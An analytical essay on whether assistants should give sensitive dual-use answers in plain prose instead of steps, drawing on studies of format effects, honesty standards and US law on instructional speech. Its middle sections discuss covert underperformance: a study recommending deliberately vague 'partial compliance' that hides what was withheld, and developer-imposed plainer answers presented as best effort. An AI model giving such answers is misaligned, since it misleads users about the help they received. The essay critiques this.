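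Two emergency examples in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 show why risk alone is a poor guide to style. In one, a user smells gas in the kitchen. The approved answer says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and suggests contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. The rejected answer gives direct orders, starting with opening the windows and unplugging the stove. Both answers use ordinary sentences and differ only in their advice and how firmly they give it. The approved answer is right to put leaving first, but its hesitant wording could delay the user. In the other example, a stranger is lingering outside the user's home at night, and the approved answer is a numbered list that begins with calling the emergency services.

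### Can a reader put the layout back?

A plainer style protects little if anyone can undo it by asking a model to turn the paragraph into steps. People already ask models to reformat answers. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT conversations, quotes one student who told it to "re-answer my question in paragraph form and in simpler terms", and asking for steps takes no more effort than that.

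The conversion is also cheap at scale. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract procedures from 980,000 web pages, which yielded 351,000 goals with ordered steps for $5,717, or about 1.6 cents each. However, they chose pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials, so many probably had clear steps already. GPT-4.1 judged 96.6% of the procedures in their test set to be reasonable ways of reaching the goal, but it had helped to produce those procedures.

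Turning text into bullets doesn't require AI. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses fixed rules to prepare instructions for small language models. For example, it splits sentences of more than 20 words at a conjunction and puts the instructions into bullets.

A model could still make mistakes when converting text that leaves the order or the reasons unclear. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) reports that models can reliably fit text into a required structure, but that getting the causes and goals right is an open problem for teaching materials. A complete paragraph that gives its actions in order should be much easier to convert.

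Reformatting a text cannot recover facts it never contained, although a model might guess them. Chang and colleagues describe a model's eight numbered steps for making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The steps left out cooking times and when to take the lid off, so the researchers counted the recipe as a critical failure despite its tidy layout.

OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lets an assistant reformat restricted text that the user has supplied, because someone who already has the text gains little from a new layout and could use other tools anyway. The assistant must not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions. By that reasoning, once an assistant has given a full answer in paragraphs, turning it into numbered steps adds little risk.

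#### Models that read prose

The reader of an answer is increasingly another AI system that will carry out the task. If models worked much better from lists than from prose, prose might slow them down even when it didn't slow people.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models on facts about an invented universe, presented as formatted lists, plain lines, prose or tables. In texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, far longer than a normal answer, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in every format. Recall differed by format only in longer texts, where prose was often among the best formats. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 87% of the facts from prose and 38% from plain lines.

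Eliav also gave the models long sets of writing rules in the same four formats. With 40 or 80 rules, four of the models followed them about as well in prose as in plain lines, to within about a percentage point. The exception was Gemini Flash, whose compliance with the 40 rules was 18 percentage points lower when they were in prose. Many of its affected replies contained what looked like leaked internal notes instead of the requested essay, so the problem may be a fault in that model.

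Carrying out a procedure is different from recalling facts or obeying writing rules, and Xu and Wu came closer to testing it in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026). They gave two models 30 computer tasks from fields such as finance and manufacturing, with or without a document explaining how to do each one. Some documents stated principles and decision rules, and others gave a checklist of steps. Xu and Wu checked that both kinds kept the essential content.

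| Document given to the model | Tasks passed, GPT-5.5 | Tasks passed, DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Principles and decision rules | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Checklist of steps | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Having either document helped a great deal, but the checklist had no clear advantage over the principles. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either one.

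The best evidence that structure helps models comes from *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4 edited Google Slides presentations, sometimes with a recording of how to do the task. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the model passed 33 with no recording, 37 with the recorded actions as a flat list, and 39 with the same actions grouped under subgoal labels. On 42 precisely worded tasks, recordings made no significant difference.

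Xing and colleagues conclude that grouping drives the effect, but grouping added only two tasks, while the recording itself added four. Across all 85 tasks, grouping alone did better than the flat list on three and worse on one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. Subgoal labels also add content, and no version was in prose, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a paragraph would hinder a model.

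*SkillsBench* (2026), which introduced the tasks that Xu and Wu used, reports a larger difference. Focused documents raised models' success by about 19 to 21 points, while "comprehensive prose" raised it by less than one. However, the documents differed in how much they covered as well as in how they were formatted. *SkillsBench* also advises writers to include specific details that a model couldn't work out for itself, which is advice about content.

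When researchers kept the meaning the same, format usually mattered less. *PromptResponse* (2026) compared identical coding problems in several formats, including Markdown, and found at most slight gains in performance. *EFFGEN* tested a set of changes to the instructions, including bullets, which together improved results by 11.2% for a very small model and 2.4% for one about 20 times larger. If the gains keep shrinking as models get stronger, prose will be even less of an obstacle for AI readers.

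### Saying that something is missing

The second policy can mislead people, because an answer with details removed may look complete. Someone who reads "Keep incompatible products apart" might assume the assistant had nothing more to offer. The assistant could prevent this by adding, "I've left out which products react with each other, so check the labels."

Anthropic asks Claude to be open when it holds back help. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the relevant passage of the constitution. When Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may keep its reasons private, but it should say that it isn't helping.

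This creates a problem for the fourth policy, which is to give full detail in a deliberately plain style. If a developer chooses paragraphs because they are harder to use, and the assistant presents the result as its best effort, that seems to fit Anthropic's description of sandbagging. If the developer thinks paragraphs are just as easy to use, there is no deception, but no safety benefit either. The developer could avoid the problem by having the assistant say that it uses a plainer style on some subjects, though users would then know to ask for steps.

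Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic holds Claude to a high standard of honesty because, as AI systems gain influence, people need to be able to trust what those systems tell them, both about the world and about the systems themselves. OpenAI also gave the subject more prominence in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

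Users' ratings may push developers the other way. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 Americans play users with good or bad motives and rate chatbot answers. Some answers were outright refusals, some were refusals with an explanation or a suggestion, and others were deliberately vague without disclosing it. Zheng and colleagues call this last type "partial compliance" and say it creates an "illusion of compliance".

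People liked full answers most and vague answers second. Vague answers scored lower than full answers on every positive rating, including transparency, but the drop was less than half as large as for flat refusals. People may have given credit for any relevant information, or they may not have noticed what was missing. They also never had to use the answers, so they had no chance to discover the gaps.

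Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to combine safety with a good user experience. An assistant could do this more honestly by saying what it left out, but they didn't test that. An assistant trained on ratings like the study's might learn to withhold detail without saying so. However, the reward models in the study often scored vague answers lowest, so current training may not have this effect.

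When models refuse, they usually do so openly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%, and said they were unable to help in only 1%. Under Anthropic's standard, a model may refuse without giving a reason but may not falsely claim to be unable to help.

An open refusal can be useful too. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, so that its answer to a harmful request begins as a refusal and moves towards a safe alternative. If someone wants to clean a drain, the model might decline to suggest a mixture of products and recommend a plunger instead.

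### Instructions, stories and intent in US law

American courts have considered whether a publisher can be responsible for a crime committed by someone who followed its instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had bought. A district court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. The Fourth Circuit appeals court disagreed and allowed the case to go to trial, but the publisher settled in 1999 before trial.

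The book's form mattered to the appeals court, which listed the power of the book's "peculiar form of instruction" among the features that set it apart from protected speech. The court also stressed how detailed and clear the instructions were. It thought its reasoning would rarely apply to a news report or drama that described a crime someone later copied, because the people who made it would not have meant to help a criminal.

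Intent was the most important factor. For the purposes of the ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped this murderer. The court warned that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew that someone could misuse its information. It also thought that a jury could infer intent from the book itself and its marketing, so the book's detail and form could be evidence of what the publisher wanted.

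According to press reports, the author first wrote *Hit Man* as a novel and turned it into a manual at the publisher's request. As a novel, it might have contained many of the same facts, but showing that the publisher meant to help murderers would have been much harder.

A federal law passed in 1999, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code, depends even more clearly on intent. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about this "by any means". Either is a crime if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans one. The law applies to information "in whole or in part", so the information doesn't have to be complete or laid out in a particular way.

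Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's stated intention can also decide whether the assistant answers. In one pair of examples, the assistant solves a simple school geometry problem for a user who asks about it in the abstract, but refuses the same calculation for a user who has said they plan to build a weapon. The formula is in any textbook, so neither the level of detail nor the format explains why the answers differ.

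The comparison with an assistant is limited. The publisher in *Rice* chose its subject and customers, whereas an assistant answers strangers who usually don't explain why they are asking. The case and the statute also concern when to punish speech, and developers may reasonably want to be more careful than the law requires. Still, neither gives developers much reason to think that turning a list into a paragraph changes their responsibility for the contents.

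### Where evidence ends and values begin

| Argument | Best reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout affects readers, including dishonest ones | The effect varies by task, and lists sometimes do no better than prose | Evidence |
| A plainer style is cheap | It is cheap for the developer, but users pay in time and mistakes | Evidence on the cost, values on who should bear it |
| Small frictions add up | People who badly want something will put up with them | Evidence |
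| Caution justifies the change when harm could be severe | Unclear safety advice can also cause severe harm | Mostly values |
| Content carries most of the risk | Layout may matter more as advice becomes more accurate | Evidence |
| Anyone can rearrange prose | Some people won't think of it or won't bother | Evidence |
| Honest users lose clarity | A developer could make exceptions for warnings and first aid | Evidence on the loss, values on how much to accept |
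| A deliberately worse answer is dishonest | The assistant could openly say that it is using a plainer style | Mostly values |

The friction argument is weaker than the retirement saving example suggests. Many people who don't fill in the form have no strong preference, whereas someone planning serious harm may be highly motivated. People can also adapt to friction, as Duggan and Payne's students did when they had to click to see their instructions.

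Exceptions for warnings and first aid would reduce the disadvantage to honest users, but an assistant would have to recognise when they applied. The cleaning question is about preventing an accident, yet it mentions substances that can produce poisonous gas. A system that screened for dangerous subjects might answer it in the plainer style, even though it needs a clear answer.

Suppose a million people ask about a dual-use subject and one in 10,000 of them means harm. If switching to paragraphs lowers everyone's chance of success by two percentage points, two more harmful attempts and about 20,000 more honest ones will fail. That ratio would be the same for a larger or smaller effect, as long as the effect was equal for both groups. It would be worse if people with harmful aims were more likely to convert the answer back into steps, but better if their tasks were longer and so depended more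 on layout.

These numbers are invented. Evidence could improve them, but it couldn't settle how many failed household repairs or badly treated burns are worth accepting to prevent one act of serious harm. For most subjects, 10,000 failures by honest users would be far too many. That number might be acceptable if the harm were catastrophic, but developers already withhold the operational detail on those subjects, so changing the layout would add little protection.
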